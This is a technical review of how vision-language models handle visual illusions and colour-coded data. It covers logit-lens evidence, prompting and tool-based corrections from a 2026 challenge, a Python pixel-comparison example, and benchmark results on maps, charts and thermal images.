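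The four beginnings rule out some simple explanations. With "The topmost dot is the", the "1" remains to the end, so the late layers don't suppress that digit in every sentence. With "The number five is the", the middle layers favour "5", so the lens doesn't produce a "1" for every text. This second control is useful because the lens can be biased. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo, an older text model, the lens favoured certain tokens until the very end of the network. They developed a corrected version, the tuned lens, which learns a separate adjustment for each layer.

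The controls don't show that the "1" came from the line. The correct digit in this figure is always 1, which is also a natural first guess for a position counted "from the top". The two control sentences contain the words "topmost" and "five", so a model can complete them without using the picture. A default "1" in the middle layers, followed by a default "5" later on, would produce the same table.

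If Qwen's "1" is a default, it probably comes from the question about dots and not from how common the digit is in text. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) reports that language models produce the digit 1 too often when they are unsure about arithmetic, but in its logit-lens readings that preference emerged only in the last few layers. Qwen's "1" appeared in the middle layers and then faded.

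Even a "1" that does come from the picture might not affect the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example using two-step questions, such as going from Dallas to Texas and then to a fact about Texas. The researchers could read "Texas" at the word "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it for another state there redirected the answer 92 to 98% of the time. They could read "Texas" just as clearly at the last word of the prompt, but after a certain layer a swap there almost never changed the answer.

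A similar swap would test the account of Qwen. If the middle layers hold the model's estimate of the dot, replacing that "1" with a "9" should change what the later layers produce. The Watanabe Illusion study reports no such experiment.

### Prompts that failed, and one that worked

The researchers then tried to correct Qwen's answer by adding text to the question. They asked each version 20 times, counting only from the top.

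| Added text | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.45 |
| The picture shows the Watanabe Illusion | 5.35 |
| The picture contains a visual illusion | 5.35 |
| Ignore prior knowledge and use only the line's pixel-level geometry | 5.20 |
| First describe the line's slope | 5.10 |
| An irrelevant remark about a quiet library | 5.55 |
| In figures like this, the line typically hits a dot near the top | 4.20 |
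| The correct answer is the first dot from the top | 1.35 |

They also tried 390 short introductions that told the model, for example, that it was a lyric poet or a savanna hunter, or that it lived in dense fog or without gravity. The average answer stayed between 5.52 and 6.40 in every condition.

The researchers take this as evidence of a deep bias that instructions can't correct, and they compare it to people who still see an illusion after learning about it. But a model that answers "five" without using the picture would be just as hard to correct. Naming an illusion it doesn't know, or asking it to pretend to be a poet, gives it no reason to choose another number.

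The instruction about pixel-level geometry also conflicted with the start of the prompt, which in every version told the model to answer from its "visual impression alone".

The last row of the table is hard to compare with people's responses. After stating the correct answer, the prompt continued, "Independently, what is your own visual estimate?" A person who still sees the line heading for the middle could answer "the fifth dot, even though I know it's the first". Qwen's mean and spread imply that 15 of its 20 answers repeated the number it had just read, and the other five were the second or third dot. Stating a wrong answer, such as the ninth dot, would show whether Qwen was copying. If its answers moved to nine, that would mean the disclosure hadn't corrected its perception.

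### Human reports or a stock answer?

The researchers propose that VLMs learn the statistics of human reports. The people who describe and label training pictures write down what they see, including their errors. If near-horizontal lines generally look flatter to people than they are, a model could learn this tendency from many ordinary descriptions and apply it to a figure it has never encountered. Its answers could then be biased even if its encoder were accurate.

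Human illusions could plausibly reach a model through language this way, but the training data would have to reflect how the images looked to people. A caption such as "a diagonal line in a circle" doesn't show how steep the line looked to the writer, and people seldom write down where a line would end if it continued. The researchers didn't examine the training data or compare models trained on different descriptions, so this explanation of the bias is a hypothesis.

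A tendency to give one default answer would explain much of the same evidence. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a similar pattern in a task with no pictures and no human illusion. They asked text-only models, including relatives of Qwen2.5-VL's language model, how many times a letter occurs in a word. Linear probes recovered the right count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, yet the models' answers were close to chance. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". According to the logit lens, its last two layers lowered the probability of the correct count and raised the probability of "1".

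People don't see only one "p" in "apple", so a correct value in the middle layers can be followed by a wrong one at the end even when there is no human bias to imitate.

Datta and colleagues could identify the stock answer because they used equal numbers of words in which the letter occurred once, twice and three times. If they had used only words in which it occurred once, Qwen2.5-3B would have seemed to count very well. The Watanabe Illusion study has the reverse problem, because on its only figure a model that guesses the middle seems to make a human error.

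VLMs show the same kind of failure on visual tasks that involve no illusion. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, a probe recovered a surface's slant almost perfectly from a small Qwen model, but VLMs tended to answer with the same few angles, such as 0°, 25° and 45°, which depended little on the picture. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on six visual tasks. The models often scored at chance, though probes at every layer did about as well as probes on the vision encoder. Their multiple-choice answers partly reflected which options they tended to choose without a picture.

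For the two Qwen models and Claude Sonnet, a stock answer is therefore the simpler explanation. It explains why the index was near 5, why counting from either end gave similar numbers, and why the prompts failed. It doesn't explain the results for Gemini or GPT-5.5 Instant, whose answers changed with the direction of counting. The researchers couldn't examine the internals of those two models.

### Moving the correct dot

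The researchers recommend that future pictures have the correct dot in the middle of the row. If the line looks too flat, answers should then be lower than the correct dot when the line rises and higher when the picture is upside down. A guess should not shift when the picture is turned over.

| Picture | Correct dot | If the line looks too flat | If the model guesses the middle | If the model always says "five" |
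|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figure | 1 | lower than dot 1 | dot 6 | dot 5 from the top, dot 7 from the bottom |
| Rising line to the middle | 6 | lower than dot 6 | dot 6 | the same |
| That picture upside down | 6 | higher than dot 6 | dot 6 | the same |
| Rising line to a lower dot | 8 | lower than dot 8 | dot 6 | the same |

The last row would be especially informative because the two errors go in opposite directions. A model with the human bias should answer nine or ten, while one whose answers drift towards the middle should answer six or seven. Testing only the middle dot has a weakness, since a model that guesses six would appear perfectly accurate.

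Testing steep lines, with the dots along the top edge, would provide a further check. Bouma and Andriessen found that lines close to vertical look even more vertical, so a model that had learned this human tendency should err towards the vertical. A general bias towards flat lines would produce the opposite error.

Much of this would take little extra work, because the 68 pictures made for the probes already contain lines at 17 angles and the code that draws them is public. Researchers could ask Qwen about those pictures and repeat the logit-lens readings. If the line points to the fourth dot and the middle layers favour "4", the model has probably worked out the direction. If those layers still favour "1", the late-layer account loses its main evidence. A picture with an empty circle would show how the model answers without a line to follow.

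### What is missing for colour

All of this concerns the direction of a line. Ranka and Chopra followed signals related to colour contrast from layer to layer, but in networks that remove noise from images. No published study appears to have traced a colour or brightness illusion through a VLM as the Watanabe Illusion study did for line direction.

The result for direction may not carry over to brightness, because an encoder that preserves a line's slope could still lose a small difference between two greys. Simultaneous contrast could also arise within the encoder, so that the two greys are already unequal when the language model receives them.

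The same two methods could test this. A linear probe, used as the decoder in the *MindSet* procedure, could show whether the encoder represents equal targets as different. A logit lens could then track the words "left", "right" and "same" through the layers of the language model. Swapping the backgrounds would make "left" the illusion answer in one picture and "right" in the other, which avoids the difficulty with the digit "1". If the probe showed equal greys, and "left" and "right" overtook "same" only in the late layers, the colour illusion would fit the researchers' account of the line illusion. A difference in the encoder that reversed when the backgrounds were swapped would suggest an earlier source.

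## Tools, prompts and image processing as corrections

Training can teach a VLM to answer both physical and appearance questions, as Mao and colleagues showed with LLaVA-1.5, but most users can't retrain the model. They can instead reword the question, process the image first or give the model tools to examine it. Entrants in the DataCV Challenge at CVPR 2026 tried all three on classic illusions.

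### Genuine figures and altered ones

In Task I of the DataCV Workshop's challenge, entrants had to get a VLM to answer yes/no questions about illusions from VI-Probe, such as whether two squares have the same colour. They could use prompts, solved examples and tools, but no training. The right answer was "yes" for every original figure and "no" for every altered image. The score was the average of the two groups' accuracies, so a model that always answered "yes" would get 50%.

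Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, found that models without tools nearly always answered "yes", and were nearly perfect on the original images but well below chance on the altered ones. They attribute this to the training data. Almost every Ebbinghaus figure online is genuine and has equal circles, so a model learns that anything resembling it has equal circles.

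Wang and Wang doubt that the models have inherited human perception. The models' correct answers about the original figures support this doubt, as GPT-5's did in VI-Probe. But a general preference for "yes" would produce the same pattern, because "yes" is always the correct answer for the original figure and Task I, unlike VI-Probe, doesn't pair each question with its opposite.

Rewording the instructions is the easiest correction, but it can replace one error with another. When Sun and colleagues told models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 21.2 points on altered size illusions and lost 18.2 on the originals. Under the challenge's scoring, its net gain was (21.2 − 18.2) / 2 = 1.5 points. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 points and GPT-5 lost 10.2. Only three of the 15 models, all from the Qwen2.5-VL family, improved on both kinds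 of picture.

### Drawing lines and comparing crops

Wang and Wang won Task I. They gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family tools for drawing lines and shapes, cropping part of a picture, and placing two crops side by side. In their prompt, they divided the questions into seven kinds and recommended a series of steps for each. The model could use up to ten rounds of tool calls. Every call produced a new copy of the picture, so the model could return to the original.

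A drawn line adds a straight edge to compare with the target, while a crop mostly removes information. If the crop contains only the target, the encoder no longer receives the inducer next to it. Enlarging the crop can also help with thin elements, because a bar too narrow to fill a single image patch may then fill several.

Wang and Wang say that accuracy was similar on the validation and test sets, but give no figure. *Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a ranking in which the top team scored 71.67%. The ranking identifies that team only by username, but the score is presumably Wang and Wang's.

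Some of the remaining errors occurred after the model had produced the right evidence. In the Hering figure, straight lines look bowed because they cross a fan of other lines. The model was instructed to draw a straight line at the same height as the target line and crop the area around both. It usually put the line in the right place, but it often answered that the target was straight even when the target clearly curved away from the drawn line.

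Wang and Wang think the model's prior belief overrode the visual evidence. That evidence was in the picture, but the model may not have registered it. The model only has to estimate a height to place the line, but it has to detect a gap that may be just a few pixels wide to identify the curve. Researchers could test this by showing the model the two lines without the fan in a new conversation. If it then identified the curve, poor perception alone couldn't explain the original error.

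In Task II, which covered a wider range of pictures, the model could also use a tool that reads the colour at a point, so it didn't have to judge colours by eye. In one case the tool returned #8F8F8F and #909090, which are grey levels 143 and 144. The model noted the difference but concluded that the colours were "effectively the same".

Wang and Wang count this as a failure to draw the right conclusion. But they also found that JPEG compression can shift the average colour of a region by several levels, which sometimes made the model report a difference between targets that were originally equal. A one-level difference could therefore come from a deliberate alteration or from compression, and the two colour values alone don't show which. Compression also left grey fringes between coloured areas, which the model mistook for boundary lines.

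Models can also call an image tool and then ignore the result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models on five benchmarks and found that this happened often. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the minority of cases in which the model needed the tool and used its result. So even when a log shows that a model cropped the correct patches, the crops may not have affected its answer.

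### Removing the inducers first

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, left fewer decisions to the model. Their program identified the type of illusion from keywords in the question and usually changed the picture before Claude Opus 4.6 received it:

- For two small squares on different backgrounds, it cropped the middle of each half of the picture and placed the crops side by side on neutral grey.
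- For the Cornsweet figure, it kept a narrow strip from each end, discarding the gradient that causes the illusion. It then doubled the colour saturation and multiplied the contrast by 1.5.
- For an Ebbinghaus figure with orange central circles, it kept only the orange pixels and laid a mirrored copy of the left half over the right half. Circles of different sizes leave a visible ring.
- For the Poggendorff figure, it fitted a line to the visible red segment and extended it across the bar.

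Raising the contrast can't make two equal patches differ, because the same calculation applies to both. It can increase a real difference of 3 grey levels to 4.5, but it also magnifies compression errors. For circles in contrast figures, the program enhanced the whole picture, so it kept the backgrounds that induce the illusion and may even have strengthened them.

The right image processing depends on the question. Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) found that a filter that removes fine detail helps models recognise images hidden inside other pictures. The same filter would be a poor choice for comparing two greys, since it blends each target with its background.

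Zha and colleagues also told Claude what to look for, such as a ring, which would mean that the circles differ in size. These instructions may have mattered, because adding grids and alignment marks made most models worse on altered images in VI-Probe. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they changed only the prompt, telling Claude to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". That pushes the model towards the stock answer, "equal", and will cause errors whenever a real difference is small.

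The system scored 90.48% overall, with 98.57% on the original images and 82.38% on the altered ones. The table shows how accuracy changed as the researchers added parts to the system.

| Version | Sample of 63 images | Full test set of 630 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processing and a simple prompt | 77.77% | 56.67% |
| With reference lines and highlighted targets | 87.30% | 73.10% |
| With special prompts and voting as well | 98.41% | 90.48% |

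The full test set is more reliable than the small sample, where the whole improvement in the middle row comes from six pictures. In the last step, Claude received the new prompts and answered each question five times, and the majority answer was used. In a separate check on the sample, taking the majority of five answers raised accuracy by only 3.4 points over a single answer, so the prompts probably contributed more than the voting.

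Zha and colleagues report that Claude scored 62.75% on the sample without help, and 74.51% when they sharpened every picture and raised its contrast, regardless of the illusion. These percentages match 32 and 38 correct answers out of 51, but they don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 63, so the comparison may not have used the same pictures as the final system. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to faulty processing of unusual layouts, remembered answers and barely visible differences. They don't give separate results for colour.

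### Instructions that leave the picture unchanged

Guo and colleagues changed only the prompt. They told the model not to estimate lengths, angles or other quantities, to consider the targets separately from the background, and to question its first answer before giving a final one. For colour questions, they also told it to isolate the surfaces it had to compare.

Prompts don't add or remove information about the picture. Cropping removes the background before the encoder processes the image, but an instruction to ignore the background usually reaches only the language model, after the encoder has finished. If the encoder has made two equal greys differ, or has lost a small difference between two unequal ones, the instruction can't restore the original values. It can help when the language model has the necessary information but would otherwise answer from memory.

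| Entry | Originals | Altered images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 81.43% | 61.90% | 71.67% |
| Guo and colleagues, second place | 70.48% | 67.62% | 69.05% |
| Seventh place | 83.33% | 34.76% | 59.05% |
| Zha and colleagues, from their own paper | 98.57% | 82.38% | 90.48% |

The first three rows come from the ranking by Guo and colleagues. Of the nine teams listed, the seventh-placed team did best on original images but worse than guessing on altered ones. Guo and colleagues did about equally well on both, which suggests their model relied less on the stock answer, but it was still wrong about roughly three pictures in ten. They don't report how the same model performed without the instructions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

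Their one worked example doesn't settle the matter either. It shows two aligned line segments that look misaligned because a bar covers the gap between them. The model's output describes extending the segments and finding them aligned. That is correct, but it is also the standard answer for this figure, and the model hadn't drawn anything. An altered copy with segments that were actually misaligned would have been more informative.

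Zha and colleagues say they took second place, 0.47 points behind the winner. This conflicts with the ranking, in which no team scored above 71.67%, and the workshop gave its second prize to Guo and colleagues. The entrants used different models, so the scores don't show which method works best.

### Measuring two greys with code

When a question is about the physical colours in an image, the model doesn't have to judge them. Suppose a PNG image is 1,200 pixels wide and 600 high. The background has a value of 64 in the left half and 192 in the right half. Each half contains a grey square, 200 pixels wide, with a value of 128. The left square covers columns 200 to 400, the right square covers columns 800 to 1,000, and both cover rows 200 to 400.

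One correction is to crop a box of 100 by 100 pixels from the middle of each square, well away from the edges, and place the two crops side by side, with a gap between them, on a plain background of 160. In the simple Mach-Hering calculation, both crops then produce the same signal, 128 − 0.2 × 160 = 96, so the surroundings no longer make them look different.

A VLM that looks at the new picture has an easier comparison to make, but its answer still depends on its encoder. If the right square had a value of 131, the model might miss the difference even with the inducers gone. A few lines of Python can compare the stored values instead:

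```python
from PIL import Image
import numpy as np

image = np.asarray(Image.open("squares.png").convert("RGB")).astype(int)
left = image[250:350, 250:350]      # rows, then columns
right = image[250:350, 850:950]

print(left.mean(axis=(0, 1)), right.mean(axis=(0, 1)))
print(abs(left - right).max())
```

For the equal squares, the code prints an average of 128 in all three colour channels for both crops and a largest difference of 0. If the right square has a value of 131 instead, it prints averages of 128 and 131 and a largest difference of 3.

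Once the boxes are in the right places, even a strong human-like bias in the vision encoder wouldn't affect the result of this step. The code reads numbers directly from the file, and the language model receives the result as text.

The model usually has to find the squares by looking, so it can misplace the crop boxes. If it places the right-hand box over columns 750 to 850, half of the crop is background, and the average is (192 + 128) / 2 = 160. The code then reports a difference of 32 levels between two equal squares. Printing the lowest and highest values in each crop would reveal the mistake, because a flat grey square contains only one value and this crop contains two.

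The example with #8F8F8F and #909090 shows that a model can also misjudge correct measurements. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference counts and let the code apply that limit. For an uncompressed drawing the limit can be zero, but a JPEG needs some allowance for compression errors. The code should also read the original file, because a resized copy may contain blended values. This only determines whether the pixel values match, not whether the two checks in the checker-shadow figure have the same paint.

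According to Wang and Wang, Task I prohibited systems that used measurement to reach their answers. Its scores therefore measure how much entrants could help a model judge pictures by looking. A system allowed to run code might do much better on the same images.

### Two broader benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 include many pictures where measuring pixels would help little. *Seeing Is Believing?* has 1,004 multiple-choice questions and supplied the material for Task II. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* has more than 3,000 questions about 650 real-world images. The table gives overall scores for some of the strongest models on each benchmark.

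| Benchmark | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Seeing Is Believing?* | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.23% |
| | OpenAI o3 | 60.20% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 53.52% |
| *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.39% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 59.22% |
| | Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 57.28% |

These scores mostly measure whether a model can recognise and explain what is in a puzzling picture, and much less whether it makes the same errors as people. For example, some colour questions in *Seeing Is Believing?* involve finding a number hidden in a pattern. A model that can't find the number hasn't experienced a colour illusion. People answered 85.57% of the colour questions correctly, so most of these pictures did not fool them the way a good contrast illusion would.

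Some questions hardly require the picture. Given only the text, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 87.95% of the questions about motion illusions, probably because it is easy to guess whether a printed pattern is moving. It scored 25.87% on colour questions, slightly below random guessing.

The scoring method can affect results as much as the choice of model. The researchers graded every answer twice, once with a program that searched for the chosen letter and once with another language model. On motion illusions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.87% when graded by the program and 99.36% when graded by the language model. Its overall score averages the two methods, and would be about 73.7% with the language model's grades alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.01% without it and 54.86% or 54.32% with it, depending on the prompt.

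The other benchmark has questions about whether an object is really present, what the picture shows and why it is misleading. In one example, someone has painted a grey convertible on the side of a van, and the model has to say whether there is a real convertible in the scene. Questions about causes include both what is really there and what people think they see, so the model only has to explain the mismatch. Letting GPT-5.5 reason first raised its accuracy on these questions from 62.72% to 66.88%. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 67.98% to 64.65% on questions about what was present.

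The researchers also looked for human-like errors more directly by asking models to describe the pictures freely. They sorted the descriptions into those that matched the human mistake, those that matched reality and those that matched neither. Depending on the model, roughly 30 to 60% matched neither, mostly because the model described other parts of the scene instead of the illusion.

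## Reading data and instructions from images

A heat map represents numbers as colours. If the surrounding cells make a cell look lighter than it is, the reader gets the wrong number. Colour also conveys instructions, such as the red of an emergency stop or the pale grey of a disabled button on a screen.

### What a small shift does to a value

Suppose a heat map shows values from 0 to 100 as greys from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A cell with grey level g then stands for

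value = 100 × g / 255

A cell with a grey level of 128 stands for a value of 50.2. If dark neighbours make it look 10 levels lighter, the reader will match it to level 138 and read the value as 54.1, about 4 too high.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the greys in the key are. In a key of 16 evenly spaced greys, neighbouring entries are 17 levels apart, so a shift of 10 makes the reader pick the next entry, an error of 6.7. On a map with only five greys, about 64 levels apart, the reader still picks the right entry after the same shift.

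The key's surroundings can also change how light its colors look. If the cell looks 10 levels lighter than it is and the matching entry in the key, printed on a white page, looks 10 levels darker, the shifts total 20 levels, which is an error of about 8 in the value read. If both look lighter by the same amount, the shifts cancel.

### People misreading maps

Ware (1988), in *Color Sequences for Univariate Maps*, measured this kind of error in people. He designed a pattern to produce strong contrast, with a small disc at the centre of a smooth gradient. Ten people chose the colour closest to the disc's from a key of 16. On a grey scale, their choices erred consistently away from the colour around the disc, as simultaneous contrast predicts.

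The average error with a rainbow scale, which ran from magenta through blue, green and yellow to red, was less than a third of that with any of the other four scales. Ware's explanation is that the visual system compares colours in three ways (light against dark, red against green, yellow against blue) and that contrast pushes a colour away from its surroundings in each. On a grey scale, a push towards white always moves the reading in the same direction along the key. A rainbow scale keeps changing direction between red and green and between yellow and blue, so a push doesn't consistently move the reading up or down the key.

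The rainbow's larger steps may also have helped. In the values sent to the screen, each fifth of Ware's rainbow changes one colour channel by its full 255 levels, so the whole scale covers 5 × 255 = 1,275 levels, or 85 for each step of the key. A step on a plain grey scale is 17 levels in every channel. A shift of 10 levels is therefore more than half a step on the grey scale but less than an eighth of a step on the rainbow.

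Ware then had twelve people read values from a real map of sea-surface height in the North Atlantic. They again made smaller errors with the rainbow than with the grey scales, as they did with a new scale that grew steadily lighter while passing through several hues. The five participants with a background in surveying did no better than the seven computer science students. Ware concludes that experience with maps is unlikely to help, though a modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups this small.

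In another of Ware's experiments, people rated the grey scales as better than the rainbow scale at showing slopes and ridges. Mapmakers often use scales that run from light to dark, which are the most prone to errors from contrast.

### VLMs reading shaded maps

The largest recent test of VLMs on such maps is *Toward AI-Friendly Cartography* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated 5,760 maps with regions shaded from light to dark and asked 21 models 28,800 questions, such as which of two regions has the higher value. Six geography students answered a fifth of the questions and got 94.8% right.

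The choice of hue made little difference to the models. Their average accuracy ranged from 51.2% for purples to 55.5% for a yellow-green palette. All 18 palettes ran from light to dark, so the comparison doesn't test Ware's advice to use a rainbow palette.

Lightness mattered more. In one condition, the researchers halved the differences between shades by moving each one halfway towards the middle of the scale, so five shades with lightness values of 95, 75, 55, 35 and 15 would become 75, 65, 55, 45 and 35. This reduced the models' accuracy, but raising the contrast above the usual level helped only slightly. People were hardly affected, scoring 95.5% with normal contrast and 94.7% with low contrast.

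Shuffling the colours, so that a darker shade no longer meant a higher value, also hurt most of the models, particularly when they had to compare or rank regions. People's accuracy fell too, from 95.7% to 91.7%. The researchers had expected a weak effect on the models, because they thought models mainly process local visual patterns and the shades were still easy to tell apart. Perhaps the models ignore the legend and assume that darker means more. If so, they should mostly err by naming the darker region. But a shuffled map is also harder to read properly, because comparing two regions requires looking up both colours instead of just seeing which is darker.

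Models make similar mistakes on other map tests. In *MapVerse* (2026), they misread legends and confused similar colour gradients. In *FRIEDA* (2025), misreading the legend was among Gemini 2.5 Pro's three most frequent errors. *MapIQ* (2025) found that accuracy was lower on maps of less familiar subjects. Its researchers suspect that prior knowledge is part of the reason, so a model may sometimes get a value right without reading the shading.

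### Where the reading goes wrong

*LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides chart reading into stages to find out which one fails. A model must read the legend, match each entry to the right line, bar or cell, and then extract a value. GPT-5.6-sol, the best model tested, scored 91% on reading the legend, 84% on matching and 78% on extracting values. It got every step right on only 52% of questions. The charts include heat maps with continuous colour bars, but the published scores combine these with other chart types.

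Some right answers came from using a line's position in the legend as its rank in the chart. This shortcut often works because many legends list entries in the same order as the lines, from top to bottom. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-27B for a line's rank, it was right 58% of the time if the two orders matched and 30% if they didn't. When they didn't match, 36% of its answers gave the line's legend position instead. When the researchers hid the one legend entry that a question depended on and left the others visible, the model declined to answer only about 2% of the time, so a user would usually have received a confident guess.

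Charts with many colours may be especially difficult. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) sorted 309 wrong answers from four models by cause. Misread values made up a large share of Claude's errors on stacked bars and pie charts, while its errors on line and area charts were more varied. The researchers hypothesise that several shades make it harder to separate the colour that labels a value from the height or angle that represents it. Claude made only 67 of the errors.

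### Temperatures from false colours

Thermal cameras produce pictures in which colour stands for temperature, with a colour bar as the key. In *ThermEval*, Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked people and 25 VLMs to read temperatures from such pictures. The table gives the average error in degrees Celsius.

| | At a marked point | For a body part, such as the forehead |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.73 | 2.04 |
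| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.86 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 8 billion parameters | 2.88 | 2.14 |
| The same Qwen model after fine-tuning | 1.55 | 1.03 |

Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than people on both tasks. But when asked which of two people had the warmer forehead, nose or chest, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 84% for people.

A model can have a low error without reading the colours. Skin temperatures vary little, so a plausible guess will be close. Two of the smaller models sometimes answered 37°C, normal body temperature, whatever the picture showed. ChartGemma, a small model built for charts, did no better than chance at detecting whether a picture had a colour bar. Yet in laboratory pictures its temperature estimates were off by only 1.0 to 1.2 degrees, about the same as people's.

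The published averages are not enough to tell whether simultaneous contrast caused the human error of 2.73 degrees. Contrast would make readings too high next to cold areas and too low next to warm ones, but the averages don't include the direction of the errors.

These tests show that VLMs misread colour-coded data, but none links the misreadings to an illusion. They also used images prepared for testing, not records of mistakes in real use. Ware showed that contrast causes such errors in people, but the illusion experiments only suggest that it also causes them in VLMs.

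A simple, direct test would show a model two copies of a heat map, with a cell of value 128 surrounded by dark cells in one and light cells in the other, and ask for the cell's value in each. If the backgrounds affect the model as they affect people, it should report a higher value for the cell among dark cells. The model couldn't get the value by recalling a famous illusion.

### ColorBench and the effect of removing colour

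*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 VLMs on a wider range of colour tasks. It lists test-kit readings among the uses its questions cover but does not score them separately. In one task that resembles data reading, the models chose the numerical code of a single flat colour from several options. GPT-4o was right 40.6% of the time, Gemini 2 Flash 52.1%, and the best open model, with 72 billion parameters, 63.5%. The colour had no surroundings that could mislead the models, so part of the difficulty must come from turning a colour into a number.

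Two of the other tasks are about misleading colours. The illusion task has 93 questions, most of them about whether objects share a colour. The camouflage task has 70 questions, such as how many seahorses are in a picture.

| | Illusions | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.0% | 83.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 58.1% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 44.1% | 72.9% |

The human scores come from three people who answered 50 questions per task, so small differences from the models mean little.

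Liang and colleagues then converted the pictures to greyscale. Accuracy fell on most of the tasks, as expected for questions about colour, but most models did better on illusions and camouflage. The researchers conclude that colour had misled the models on those two tasks.

For camouflage this is easy to believe, since an animal that matches its background in colour may still differ in outline and texture. The result for illusions is less clear. A common greyscale formula is

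grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Greyscale conversion turns a red of (200, 40, 40) and a green of (40, 121, 40) into the same grey, 88. It can therefore remove a real difference between targets as well as a misleading background. A model would then answer "same" more often, which is correct only when the targets are equal. The greyscale results don't separate equal targets from unequal ones. The conversion also leaves lightness illusions such as the checker-shadow figure almost unchanged.

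At least some of the illusion questions use unequal targets. In one published example, two blocks actually differ in shade, and one of the wrong options is the familiar explanation that they only appear to differ because of shadows. Such questions may help explain why models with larger language models scored higher on most tasks but slightly lower on illusions. GVIL might suggest that these models were more susceptible to the illusions, but they could also have been more likely to recall the standard explanation when it was wrong.

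Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect, raising the overall scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash by more than 4 points but lowering their illusion scores by 6.4 and 3.2 points. Liang and colleagues looked at the answers and found that longer reasoning could draw a model's attention to the misleading surroundings. However, the drops amount to only six and three questions. Also, o3, which always reasons before it answers, had the highest illusion score of any model.

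### Controls, signs and faint text

The experiments on illusions don't cover software that operates a screen or follows a sign, so their relevance here is a matter of inference.

Judging a colour by its surroundings is often the right approach. A label with a grey value of 110 might mark an unavailable button on a dark screen but could be ordinary text on a light one, so a model has to compare the label with its background and with the other buttons. Similarly, if a photograph has a strong blue tint, a person would still want the model to call a red warning lamp red.

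Simultaneous contrast could make the same grey look brighter on a dark panel than on a light one, so an unavailable button on a dark panel might look active. Software that can read from the program which buttons are available doesn't need to judge by appearance.

Colour names can also make instructions ambiguous. Frontera Del Valle (2026) reports in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* that five models named the same colour wheel in five different ways, so "press the turquoise button" may not mean the same thing to all of them. In a test on photographs, a small Qwen model chose the right one of nine locations 68.5% of the time when the options were in words, but only 20.0% when the same locations were given as pixel coordinates. A wrong click therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to see the right button.

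A model may miss a faint caveat that a person can read in the original image, because shrinking the image can reduce the text's contrast. Suppose the letters have a pixel value of 235 on a white background of 255. If software shrinks the image until a stroke fills only a third of a pixel, that pixel will have a value of about 248, and the difference from the background drops from 20 levels to 7. Models can also read text that people overlook.

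### Characters hidden in a background

A word can also be large and obvious to people but invisible to a model. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the IlluChar collection to study this in *SMSP*. Each picture hides digits, letters or Chinese characters in a texture, such as random noise, or in a realistic scene. In the scenes, light and dark areas form the characters. A viewer sees the scene up close and the characters from a distance or with half-closed eyes.

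Ten people read about 99% of them. The table gives six models' accuracy on the same characters printed on plain white, on the hidden versions, and on the hidden versions after the researchers processed them.

| Model | Plain | In texture | In a scene | Texture, processed | Scene, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3% | 28.5% | 4.9% | 83.5% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 73.8% | 56.6% |
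| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7% | 20.0% | 4.4% | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2% | 16.7% | 3.8% | 87.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 62.9% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 58.6% | 41.9% |

The processing imitates squinting and stepping back by removing fine detail, shrinking the picture and placing it on a white canvas of the original size. The strongest setting keeps only patterns that repeat at most six times across the 1,000-pixel picture, then shrinks the result to 100 pixels. The mildest keeps patterns that repeat up to 25 times and shrinks the result to 400 pixels. The model receives three processed copies along with the original.

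It needs more than one copy because the best setting depends on the size of the characters. With only the strongest setting, Qwen3-VL-8B read 76% of the large characters and 47% of the small ones. With only the mildest, it read 15% of the large characters and 88% of the small ones.

Tu and colleagues attribute the failures to fine texture, which they conclude draws the model's attention away from broader shapes. In a CLIP encoder, nearly all the areas with the most attention lay on the characters when the background was white, but fewer than 60% did when the characters were hidden. That share rose as the researchers filtered out more fine detail.

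The attention maps don't prove that this is the cause. A white background has nothing else to attend to, and filtering makes the characters more visible, which could draw attention to them whatever the original problem was. Size may also be part of the explanation. A stroke 100 pixels wide spans several image patches, each filled mostly with texture, and no single patch shows both of its edges. After shrinking, the whole stroke can fit into one patch. Leaving out the shrinking step cut accuracy on large characters from 77% to 43%, which supports a role for size.

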